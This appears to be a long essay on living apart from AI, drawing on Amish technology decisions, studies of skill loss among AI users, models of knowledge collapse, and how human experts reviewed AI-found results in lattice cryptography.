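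The Amish judge a device mainly by what it would do to the community. According to an Amish publication that Nolt quotes, there is nothing wrong with the car itself, but free use of cars sends family members off "in all directions". Most districts refuse grid electricity because a house with sockets in every room is ready for any appliance, whereas a family that relies on batteries and bottled gas has to decide about each appliance separately.

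Many districts also let members use things they are not allowed to own. Hiring a driver, for example, keeps a member dependent on another person in a way that owning a car would not. The rules are strictest in schools and homes, and loosest on distant building sites. According to Peaceful Societies, carpentry shops run their tools on compressed air from a diesel engine, which one minister said nobody had yet found a way to use for a television.

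### A century of arguing about telephones

In the early 1900s, Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones at home. Gossip over the lines led to quarrels, and in 1910 the families gave up their phones together. They still needed to make some calls, so groups of households put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved phones closer to their shops. Nolt found advertisements listing 6:30 to 7:00 a.m. as the best time to call, when the owner would be standing beside an outdoor phone.

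Amish builders began using cell phones in the early 1990s, on sites that had no landline yet. This seemed a small extension of an old practice until phones got cameras and, after 2007, fast access to the internet, which was already taboo. In 2014, Amish parents in Lancaster asked a businessman who had given up his cell phone to talk to their teenagers. He mentioned pornography and social media, but he was more worried about judgement. He argued that people can't consistently make good choices on their own, and that a phone in a pocket hides their choices from everyone who could advise them.

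Some districts compromised on a box that connects an ordinary cordless phone to the wireless network. It can't send texts or go online, and it is too big to hide. Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a similar "black-box phone" from a settlement where about 100 building crews left for work each day. The whole crew shares one phone, which runs off a vehicle's cigarette lighter. Amish businesses can also buy a word processor with no modem, sound or games, and they can pay for a service that lets them exchange email by fax.

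The Amish do not always follow these rules. During three years of fieldwork, Ems repeatedly met people who owned cell phones although their churches forbade it. One minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account. Ems sees this as freedom to adapt, within limits that families and churches keep discussing.

The process is also slow. This did little harm with telephones, which changed slowly, but AI products change within months. If a district watched one for three years before voting, the product might no longer exist by the time of the vote.

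### Growth by birth

The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 421,200 Amish people in North America in June 2026, about 10,245 (2.5 percent) more than a year earlier. Since 2017 the population has grown by 32 percent, or a little over 3 percent a year. The Young Center says the population doubles about every 20 years, but doubling would take 22 years at the average rate since 2017 and 28 years at the latest rate. The estimates come from almanacs, newsletters and local informants, so one slower year may mean nothing. In the year to June 2026, the Amish founded 43 settlements and closed none.

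Almost all Amish population growth comes from births. In December 2025 the demographers Cory Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff published a study of church directories covering about 263,000 people, roughly 90 percent of the Amish at the time. Anderson told Penn State that Amish women have 6.1 children on average and that about 85 percent of people born Amish stay. Very few outsiders join. Amish America's *Study: Only 154 People Have Joined the Amish in Nearly a Century* notes that the count excludes converts from closely related churches and that many of the 154 later left.

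At 6.1 children per woman, the Amish population would hold roughly steady even if two-thirds of each generation left, so growth alone is weak evidence that the Amish pass on their way of life well. The 85 percent who stay are better evidence, because the Amish baptise people only when they are old enough to choose. A church may shun someone who breaks baptismal vows, but people can leave, and most who do stay close to Amish communities. Leaving also removes many of the people who would otherwise push to change the rules. kh's settlers would have nowhere to go, so their communities would have to live with every dissenter.

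Openness to the outside doesn't seem to help an Amish church grow. *Amish Population Pyramids* compared three Amish groups in Holmes County, Ohio, and found that the two stricter ones were growing faster than the more accommodating New Order. The comparison covers only one settlement, and stricter families may simply have more children. The Amish faith did not last in Europe, where the last congregation merged with a Mennonite church in 1937.

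### School until fourteen

Amish children leave school after the eighth grade, at about 14. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)* quotes an Amish teacher in Delaware who had done so herself: "Since we lead a simple life, this is all the education we require". Wisconsin required attendance until 16 and prosecuted Amish parents who refused. The state argued before the US Supreme Court that the Constitution protected religious belief but not conduct. As *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)* recounts, Chief Justice Warren Burger rejected this argument, and the parents won. Burger accepted that learning on the farm and at home after eighth grade prepared children for Amish life.

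Two other justices worried about the children. Byron White noted that some would leave the Amish and need to make a living elsewhere. William Douglas thought the court should have asked the children what they wanted.

The ruling would not help most people who wanted to live without AI. Burger wrote that few other religious groups could make such a strong case, and that someone who rejected modern values for personal reasons, as Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would not qualify.

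### Fewer farmers, more workshops

Until the 1960s most Amish people lived on family farms. In Holmes County and northern Indiana, two of the largest settlements, fewer than 10 percent now farm full time, according to Amish America's *Do all Amish farm?*. The Young Center's *Occupations* reports that farming was replaced by hundreds of small firms making furniture, sheds and other wood products, building crews that travel long distances, and jobs in outsiders' factories. Many Amish people in northern Indiana assemble recreational vehicles.

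The number of Amish farmers has probably gone up, although farming looks like a skill in decline. The Young Center's *Population Growth* counts 200 church districts in 1951, and there are now 3,285. Even if every household farmed in 1951 and only one in ten does today, there would be about 60 percent more farming households now, assuming districts have stayed the same size. Henrich's model depends on the number of learners rather than their share of the population, so the Amish should be at least as able to keep up horse farming as their grandparents were. Amish firms also still manufacture horse-drawn farm equipment, a trade that most of America has dropped.

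The new businesses have done well. In 2016 the sociologist Donald Kraybill counted more than 2,000 in the Lancaster area, according to the Observer-Reporter's *Unique cultural strengths help Amish businesses thrive*. *Sources of enterprise success in Amish communities* attributes their high success rate to cultural, social and religious strengths, but its methods could not track firms over time. In Holmes County, the average household income of 27-year-olds from poorer homes rose by 24 percent between 2005 and 2019, the biggest relative gain of any US county, according to Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* (2024). That figure includes the county's non-Amish residents, so the gain can't be attributed to the Amish alone.

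Kraybill attributes the move out of farming in Lancaster to high land prices and a fast-growing population. No district voted to leave farming. An outside economy can change how a community lives through land prices, even if the community refuses every device it is offered.

### What outsiders provide

The Amish run their own churches and most of their schools, and are known for mutual aid, such as rebuilding a neighbour's burnt barn or sharing a large hospital bill. They rely on non-Amish people for much of what else their communities need.

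| Need | What the Amish do | What outsiders provide |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Share the cost of care | Doctors, hospitals and medicines |
| Machinery | Adapt tools and build horse-drawn equipment | Engines, batteries and solar panels |
| Income | Run farms and small firms | Customers and factory jobs |
| Order | Settle disputes and discipline members within the church | Courts, police and national defence |

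*Health Needs Assessment of Five Pennsylvania Plain Populations* reports that the Amish and similar groups have no health care providers of their own because they restrict education. They need specialists more than most people do, since they descend from a few founding families and often carry certain disease-causing genes. By Anderson's figures, they live an average of 81.2 years, a few years longer than other Americans, and outside medicine is probably part of the reason.

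Few of these dependencies reflect an absolute loss of capacity, because the Amish never trained surgeons or built diesel engines. But they rely on outsiders for these things, as people in a supplied shelter would. If deliveries stopped, those who still farm with horses could feed themselves, but most households in Holmes County would lose their livelihood.

The Amish also depend on the law. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists exemptions from military service, schooling until 16 and Social Security, the state pension scheme. To qualify for the Social Security exemption, a religious group must have existed since 1950 and have long looked after its own dependants, so no new community could claim it. The Amish are reluctant to go to court, so outsiders have had to defend these exemptions. In *Yoder*, a committee led by a Lutheran minister organised the defence. Like the Moriori, the Amish refuse to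 fight, but a government with an army protects them.

### Chatbots in Holmes County

No good research on Amish use of AI exists yet, but the journalist Erik German reported on it for New York Magazine in *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026). He describes the Wengerds, an Old Order family in Holmes County. Daniel Wengerd, a minister, helped his congregation decide to ban smartphones and social media but allow flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and filtered internet access. He used ChatGPT to write his wife a Valentine's note, and she could tell he hadn't written it himself.

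*The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, Harrison Dupré's summary of the report, describes Amish men using chatbots for emails, contracts and spreadsheets. Ian Wengerd, whose metalworking firm employs about 30 people, said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. The men use AI almost entirely at work. John Wengerd, 19, said he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions because he has no device there.

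The Wengerds are unusual. Marcus Yoder, a local historian, makes an informed guess that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000, that would be under 2,000 people.

Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes a case that should worry anyone planning a selectively connected shelter. Lewis Wengerd, whose church bans smartphones, needed to research an excavator, so he called ChatGPT's telephone number on his flip phone. His church had approved the device years before it could be used to reach an AI. Rules about equipment work as long as each machine does a known job. To keep AI out, or to admit it only for some purposes, a district would have to make rules about conversations that neighbours can't see. The Lancaster businessman objected to cell phones for the same reason,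 and his objection applies to ordinary phone calls too.

### If the neighbour were an AI-run economy

The Amish are strong evidence that people can maintain demanding institutions for generations next to a far richer society, even when their children are free to leave. Their belief that this life is a journey to heaven helps them do so. Kraybill told Michigan Public (2013) that pilgrims don't want to become too engaged in this world. People who joined a settlement only because they disliked AI would need another reason to put up with the inconvenience.

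Living beside an AI-run frontier could also be harder than living beside the United States. Amish firms earn money by selling to people who can't make furniture or build houses more cheaply themselves. If machines did both for almost nothing, some customers would still pay extra for handmade goods, but their spending might not support several hundred thousand people. Richer neighbours could also bid up the price of land much further, and a growing population needs more land every year. A government could reserve land for the community, but the community would then depend on outsiders for one more exemption.

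Berkman Klein Center's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024) quotes an essay in which the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman asks whether writers and scholars have any hope of slowing AI, and whether society could have an "Amish-inspired conversation" about what it wants from the technology. The Amish have had such conversations for over a century, but only about what to let into their own communities. Their refusal to own cars did not slow the car industry, and they never meant it to.

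Someone with eight years of school and a lifetime among neighbours can judge what a telephone does to a family, but not whether an AI system that runs a hospital or a power grid is safe. A community that wanted a say in such judgements would have to educate some of its members for much longer and let them work closely with AI. The Amish have avoided longer schooling partly because they fear that young people who get it won't come home.

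## Doctors, students, programmers and Go players: skills when AI does the work

No community has yet given up AI after years of relying on it. The closest evidence comes from people who use AI at work or school and then have to manage without it for an exam or a shift. These people aren't sheltered from AI, but in a supplied community machines also do work that people once did, so the studies suggest how fast skills might fade there when people stop practising. The results are also relevant because anyone who enters a shelter a few decades from now will probably have relied on AI for years, and will bring only the skills they can still use without it.

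Researchers call this kind of decline deskilling. Strictly, the word describes experienced people getting worse, but many of the studies follow beginners who learn less than they otherwise would have. That may be the greater danger to a shelter, because an out-of-practice expert can probably recover, while someone who never learned needs a teacher.

### Colonoscopies without the software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of the doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but they used it only on certain dates. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations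 done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. It means that doctors now missed adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would once have found them. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average.

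There are several reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took. The drop was also concentrated among the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could easily be chance. Unusually high rates tend to fall on their own, and the clinics that started with the highest rates also fell furthest. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often as before.

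Even if AI was the cause, the doctors probably had not forgotten their skills, since they still did about half of their examinations unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. This reliance might disappear if the software were removed permanently, but nobody followed the doctors to find out. A later study by Okumura and colleagues found evidence against deskilling. An editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring.

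### Learning with an answer machine

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1,000 high-school students in mathematics lessons. Some practised with an ordinary ChatGPT interface, some with a tutor designed to give hints, and some without AI. Yao (2026) summarises the results in *When the Scaffold Stays On*. Students with the ordinary interface got practice grades 48 percent higher than those without AI, but did 17 percent worse in an exam where nobody had AI. The hint-giving tutor also raised practice grades, and its users did no worse in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

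The study shows that students can finish many exercises without learning much from them. It doesn't show that anyone forgot mathematics they already knew, because the students had only four 90-minute sessions and the 17 percent is a gap between groups. A change in the tutor's design removed the harm, which is the more useful result for a settlement that plans to use AI tutors.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, found something similar among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 mostly junior engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them knew, and then gave them a quiz. Those who had used an AI assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*. The AI users' average was therefore about a quarter lower, not 17 percent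 lower as news reports said. They finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

The engineers' quiz scores depended more on how they used the assistant than on whether they had one. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked it to explain concepts scored 65 percent or more, about as well as those without AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. The engineers chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations. They also took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they remembered later.

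An experiment with law students had the opposite result. Some used AI to write a memo that drew together a set of legal materials, and the researchers expected them to struggle later when they had to apply the rules alone. They did better than the students who had written the memo unaided, according to Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. Schwarcz says that legal training teaches people to question an answer and test it on hypothetical cases. But when all the students later used AI to revise their work, weak drafts improved and strong ones got worse.

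### Months and years of use

Longer studies suggest that AI does least harm to people who were already skilled. Autor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI drafting tool to some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months, then tested everyone without it. The newsletter The Signal reports that the lawyers who had used AI still did better than the others, by 0.32 standard deviations. The senior lawyers accounted for this, with a lead of 0.45. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but more of them did either well or badly than in the control group. The control group was probably small. The AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, which appears to cover the same trial, describes a plan to have twice as many lawyers with AI as without, partly to help Google win users for its product.

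In a study Yao cites, call-centre workers who had been using an AI assistant still dealt with customers faster during outages than they had before getting it. In surgery, by contrast, robots disrupted training. The expert at the console could do most of the work alone, so trainees had less to do and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working. This put the next generation's skills at risk, though not those of the senior surgeons.

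Yao's own study covers the longest period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in how they practised, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Ordinary users who showed this pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved slightly less. An increase of one standard deviation in the pattern was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to 6 percent of the average gain. There was no clear difference among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among newer entrants to one of these contests, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with somewhat better team scores, although this result was of borderline statistical significance.

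Yao's explanation is that qualifying rounds without AI filter out people who let it do their practice for them. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Good programmers also solve problems at the first attempt without AI, and the change in practice didn't closely coincide with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT.

If these results hold more widely, the opening date of a shelter matters a lot. One that opened in 2030 could recruit surgeons and engineers who had trained before AI, and they could teach the rest. By 2070 nearly all of them would have died or retired. The organisers could still test how well applicants work without AI, as the programming contests do, but testing wouldn't help if too few applicants had the skills.

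### Why Go players got better

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have made. After superhuman programs appeared, the professionals made better decisions. They also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same situation, and these new moves were better than new moves had been in the past.

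There was no comparison group of professionals who had never seen the programs, but the timing makes other explanations less likely. The measure is also biased, because a professional who memorises the openings a program plays most often will score well when a similar program evaluates the game, even without understanding why the moves work. Chess computers had a smaller effect of the same kind, raising players' ratings by about 11 points a year. Most of that gain went to weaker players, and those at world-champion level did not gain.

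Go players still had to win their games without help, which probably explains much of the contrast with the students. Yao makes this argument about chess, where the computer replaced the opponent and the player still did the thinking. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so players soon discover whether an idea borrowed from an AI works. It may take twenty years to discover whether an AI's idea about how to run a school works.

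A sealed community would forgo this benefit. Its players could take along the openings people had learned by the time they left, but they would never see later discoveries made outside. This relative loss would be mild if it applied only to board games, but it would matter more in mathematics or medicine. A selectively connected community might get much of the benefit without having the machine itself, by admitting records of the machine's best games or proofs for people to study.

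### When AI advice weakens the reason to learn

The studies follow individuals for a few years at most, so claims about whole societies rest on mathematical models. The best known is in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar of MIT (2026). It assumes that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as a doctor's knowledge of medicine, and knowledge of the particular case, such as the facts about one patient. Working hard on a difficult case teaches the doctor about both, and what the doctor learns about medicine adds a little to what the whole profession knows. But the doctor is rewarded only for helping the patient. If an AI system gives good advice about the patient, the doctor has less reason to make the effort, and the profession learns less.

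Let *X* be the precision of a community's general knowledge, and suppose *I* people who share what they learn each put in effort *e*. In the next period,

$$\frac{1}{X_{\text{next}}}=\frac{1}{X+\lambda I e}+\Sigma^2$$

Here *λ* is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort yields, and $\Sigma^2$ measures how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date. When *X* is small, this is close to

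$$X_{\text{next}}\approx X+\lambda I e-\Sigma^2X^2$$

so a community needs effort in proportion to $X^2$ to keep its knowledge steady.

People's effort depends on the reward, which falls as general knowledge declines because symptoms mean little to someone who knows no medicine. In the model, the reward shrinks in proportion to the square root of *X* when *X* is small. If a 1 percent cut in the reward reduces effort by *ε* percent, effort shrinks in proportion to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$.

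Suppose a small stock of knowledge halves, and the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. If *ε* is 2, people still make half their former effort, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. If *ε* is 6, they make only an eighth, and knowledge declines further. The threshold is 4. When *ε* is higher than that, a community whose knowledge drops below a certain level sees it fall to zero, which the researchers call knowledge collapse.

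More accurate AI reduces effort at every level of knowledge. When *ε* is below 4, this lowers the level at which the stock settles. When *ε* is above 4, it raises the stock a community needs to avoid collapse, and beyond some accuracy no stock of knowledge can sustain itself. People are best off with moderately accurate AI, because better advice outweighs the lost learning only at first. Sharing knowledge more widely always helps, but the returns diminish strongly. In very large communities, the accuracy that people can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of *I*, much as the hardest sustainable skill does in Henrich's equation.

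These results depend on *ε*, which nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) make this their central objection in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, and add that people may spend the effort they save on harder problems, which could increase shared knowledge. The best real-world evidence for the model is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. But Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company documents. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model replaces each generation all at once, and argues that including older people who stay on would change the results about stability.

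In the basic model, AI also adds nothing to general knowledge, which is no longer true in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension. If AI makes discoveries, general knowledge never falls to zero, but more accurate AI advice still lowers it.

To prevent a collapse, Acemoglu and colleagues propose banning AI advice until knowledge recovers, then allowing it up to a fixed accuracy. A sealed shelter would in effect make the ban permanent. The ban works only if the community starts with enough knowledge, and a smaller community needs more to start with. If *ε* is above 4, a small group that arrived after generations of relying on AI could therefore keep losing knowledge even without AI. The model assumes that knowledge declines only because the world changes and leaves out forgetting, so it may overstate the danger to a settlement where little changes and understate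 it for one where people stop teaching.

### When people hand over the work

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, put forgetting at the centre. Their model follows people's ability *H* and the share of tasks *D* that they hand to an AI system of ability *K*, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=a\,(H+0.01)(1-H)(1-D)-b\,HD$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=g\,(K-H)\,D(1-D)+s\,D^2(1-D)$$

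In the first equation, people learn at rate *a* from the tasks they still do themselves and forget at rate *b* as they hand more over. They learn slowly when they know almost nothing, and the 0.01 lets them start learning again from zero. In the second, people hand over more work when the AI is better than they are (*g*) and when others are doing the same (*s*). The two equations form a feedback loop, because people who practise less get worse, which gives them more reason to use the AI.

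In simulations, people kept more than 80 percent of full ability as long as *K* was below 0.80. At 0.85 they kept 59 percent, at 0.90 they kept 16 percent, and at 0.95 less than 5 percent. Park and colleagues call the threshold near 0.85 a hypothesis, because it follows from the equations and nobody has observed it. By their comparison of test scores, GPT-4 had passed it in 2023. The patent lawyers showed no comparable collapse, although three months may be too short to see one.

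Park and colleagues set separate forgetting rates for mathematics students, colonoscopists, users of satellite navigation and airline pilots, but they based each rate on a single figure, so the model was bound to fit. They also treated the students' 17 percent as a decline, though it was a gap between groups, and calculated the colonoscopists' rate as if they had stopped practising. The pilots are a better example of forgetting. After years of flying on autopilot, 38 percent failed basic tests of whether they knew what the aircraft was doing, though the pilots' hand-flying had held up well.

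The first equation can be used to check the most alarming claim for a shelter, that a society which handed over its work for a decade would need centuries to recover. In a sealed shelter *D* is zero, and people with no ability take about 4.6/*a* units of time to reach half of full ability. People who start with a tenth of full ability take about 2.1/*a*. Losing all ability is therefore serious but reversible, since recovery takes roughly twice as long as it would if a tenth remained.

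Whether the wait lasts years or centuries depends on *a*, which Park and colleagues estimate at 0.013 from school mathematics scores in 15 countries. If the unit is a year, people would need about 350 years starting from nothing, or about 160 starting from a tenth. Children learn most of their school mathematics in about ten years, so the estimate is clearly too low for people who have teachers and books. Park and colleagues also find that recovery takes little more than a third as long if training programmes, records and apprenticeships give people a much better start.

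For people who keep using AI, they suggest compulsory practice. With *K* at 0.9, doing a fifth of all tasks without AI raises ability from 0.16 to 0.31. They describe this as preserving 92 percent more capability, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full ability. People who do two-fifths of all tasks without AI keep just over half. A supplied community could do the same by deliberately stopping deliveries for part of each year. That would also show which skills it had already lost.

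### When people copy their neighbours' use of AI

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) add AI to Henrich's model in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*. They assume that learners who use AI fall less far short of the best expert (a lower *α*) but produce more similar results (a lower *β*), so fewer of them surpass the expert by luck or experiment. Both effects are larger for someone who has AI produce most of the work than for someone who asks it for suggestions and does the work personally.

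In one set of simulations, AI that does the work halves both *α* and *β*, while AI that helps cuts *α* by 20 percent and *β* by 5 percent. Putting these figures into Henrich's formula gives the change in average skill per generation, in units of the original *β*:

| Skill and number of learners | No AI | AI helps | AI does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *α*/*β* of 7, 4,000 learners | +1.87 | +2.83 | +0.94 |
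| *α*/*β* of 8, 800 learners | −0.74 | +0.50 | −0.37 |

In the large group, AI that does the work halves the rate of progress. In the group that is too small to sustain its skill, the same AI halves the rate of decline, and AI that helps people turns the decline into improvement. A small settlement might therefore gain more from AI help than a large country would lose by misusing it. But these figures are assumptions, and in other simulations Zhong and colleagues suppose that AI reduces *β* more than *α*. Both kinds of use then slow the growth of an improving skill. People in the model also always have the AI, so "skill" here means what they can produce with its help.

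People in the model adopt the habits of anyone who is doing better than they are. Letting AI do the work gives better results at first, and in one simulation, groups that used AI as a helper took 18 generations to overtake those that let it do the work. If everybody mixes, the whole population has switched to letting AI do the work by then. But if people mostly copy members of their own group, a group that uses AI as a helper has time to pull ahead, and others then copy its habits. In one run with three groups, this happened when 85 percent of contacts were within the group, while other runs needed more than 90 percent.

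Amish districts work a little like this, since each makes its own rules and watches what its neighbours do. The boundary between groups has to allow some contact, because completely isolated groups can't copy a neighbour's success. A community that wants no AI at all has a harder task, because in the model both ways of using AI beat going without. Going without therefore doesn't spread, and it survives only where people hardly ever copy outsiders.

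## Can people judge discoveries they could not make?

People routinely judge work they could not have done themselves, such as when a customer who can't sew returns a badly made coat. If checking discoveries stays much easier than making them, a community could remain able to oversee research long after AI systems had surpassed it in that research. A good recent test comes from cryptography, where a small group had two weeks to assess what an AI had discovered about the codes that protect much of the internet.

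### A new attack on encryption

Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built such a machine, but a spy could record encrypted messages now and read them later. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore adopted replacements, including ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both are based on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking either one is like solving a large set of equations in which every answer is slightly wrong.

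On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. In *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Otto (2026) reports that unreleased Claude models produced the results. One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack module lattices, the kind used in the two standards. Module lattices have an algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient, and the attack exploits that structure. The other three papers strengthen the case for lattices without it, which are slower to use.

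The new attack matters because of how its cost grows. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel that formed that month, gives the formula in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Let *n* be the size of each structured block in the lattice. If the number of blocks stays fixed, the attack takes roughly this many steps, where *c* is a constant:

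$$n^{\,c\log_2 n}=2^{\,c\,(\log_2 n)^2}$$

Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the exponent by about 27 percent, from 64*c* to 81*c*. If the work required for the attack grew exponentially with *n*, the exponent would double. Larger blocks therefore add much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

The two standards, however, keep *n* at 256 and get extra security by adding more blocks, not by using larger ones. At that size the new attack is far slower than older ones, which are already too slow to be practical. CIRG estimates that attacking even the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than $2^{1000}$ operations, a number with 302 digits. That implies a *c* well above 15 in the formula, ignoring smaller factors. So the discovery was a real advance in mathematics, but nobody could use it to read a message.

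### What the proof checker settled

Anthropic released the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that a proof for human readers skips obvious steps, but a Lean proof must include every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows.

Experts used to look for mistakes themselves. In 2024 a researcher posted a preprint describing a fast quantum attack on lattice problems. Aaronson wrote in *That IACR preprint* that the result, if correct, would leave the main lattice systems in a precarious position. Specialists found a fatal error in a little over a week. Lean couldn't have helped them much. Users in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2024) thought it was not yet equipped to reason about quantum algorithms. Another argument against the same family of systems appeared in 2026, and Keyfactor,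 a security company, reports that three researchers needed about two weeks to prove that it didn't work. Nobody had to spend weeks looking for a hidden mistake in the November results.

But Lean checks a formal statement, and someone still has to make sure that statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. A theorem about some lattices, for instance, is much weaker than one about all of them, and Lean would accept a correct proof of either. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that only AI models had made this comparison when the papers came out. The computer scientist Richard DeMillo has long argued that mathematics becomes reliable when people discuss and reuse it. *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Number 10, 2026), a post on his blog, recalls a 1980s NASA project in which outside reviewers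 found gaps between what people had announced about some formally verified software and what they had proved.

People also can't use Lean to decide whether to change their encryption. That decision depends on how much the attack would cost, how soon someone might improve it, and what people would use instead.

### What people settled

Several members of CIRG received the drafts on 16 November. They used AI models to help optimise the attack, estimated the resources it would need, and said it was reasonable to expect improvements soon. It is still unclear whether those improvements will ever threaten real systems. CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. It also advised them to choose the highest security level they can support and to combine systems with different mathematical foundations.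 It urged AI labs to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard the labs had tried to break them.

In a short statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. It also told organisations to speed up the change.

None of the reviewers had discovered the attack, though some had studied lattices for decades. They could still say what it meant within two weeks. Their assessment also depended on research experience, because only someone who has tried to break such systems can guess how far an attack might improve.

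An earlier case shows the difference between checking and discovering more clearly. In July 2026 Anthropic announced an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Experts had been free to look for flaws in HAWK since 2022 and had missed this one through two rounds of review, but they recognised it once they saw it. The newsletter Qtonic Quantum reports that HAWK's designers had several weeks to check the mathematics in private and withdrew the system within 17 hours of the announcement.

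### Cables and proofs

For some problems, researchers can say exactly how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as towns joined by cable. To check a proposed tree, a checker compares each unused link with the links that join the same two towns through the tree. If any of those costs more than the unused link, a cheaper tree exists. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have known how to do this check in time proportional to the number of links. They had no equally fast way to find the tree without random choices until November 2026, when Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*.

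They wrote that an OpenAI model had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they had verified, simplified and clarified those ideas. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites their paper, acknowledges AI help with some of its proofs and comes with Lean files.

Simplifying a proof may help oversight more than verifying it, because more people can learn and teach a simple proof. In Henrich's model, simplifying lowers *α*, so a smaller group can keep the knowledge. But the three researchers learned to simplify proofs in a profession where people also discovered them. If AI systems make all the discoveries, the next generation of checkers will have to train some other way, and the studies of students and programmers suggest that reading finished answers is a poor substitute for working them out.

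### What the reviewers needed

The lattice review required four things: current expertise, tools, access to the results, and authority to act on the conclusions.

| What reviewers need | Sealed | Supplied | Selectively connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current expertise | What settlers brought and whatever they add | Fades unless residents keep doing research | Keeps up if enough members study outside work |
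| Tools | Those brought along | Arrive ready-made, and residents may not understand them | Those the community admits |
| Access | None to outside discoveries | Finished goods only | Whatever outsiders agree to share |
| Authority | Over its own affairs | Can refuse a delivery it can do without | Over its own affairs, plus any rights it negotiates |

Expertise is scarce even in a world of eight billion people. The 21 members listed by CIRG work at universities and companies in at least five countries. A settlement of 10 million people chosen at random would have about a 97 percent chance of including none of them. It could train its own cryptographers, but if it were sealed, they would not know about any attack discovered outside after the settlers left. That would do little harm as long as nobody outside could reach the settlement's computers.

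A community that banned AI could still use the proof checker Lean to check theorems from outside without trusting the AI that found them. Lean is ordinary software, and the core that accepts or rejects a proof is small enough for a good programmer to study. The community would have to check by hand that the formal statements match their intended meaning, and estimate the cost of an attack without the AI models that CIRG used.

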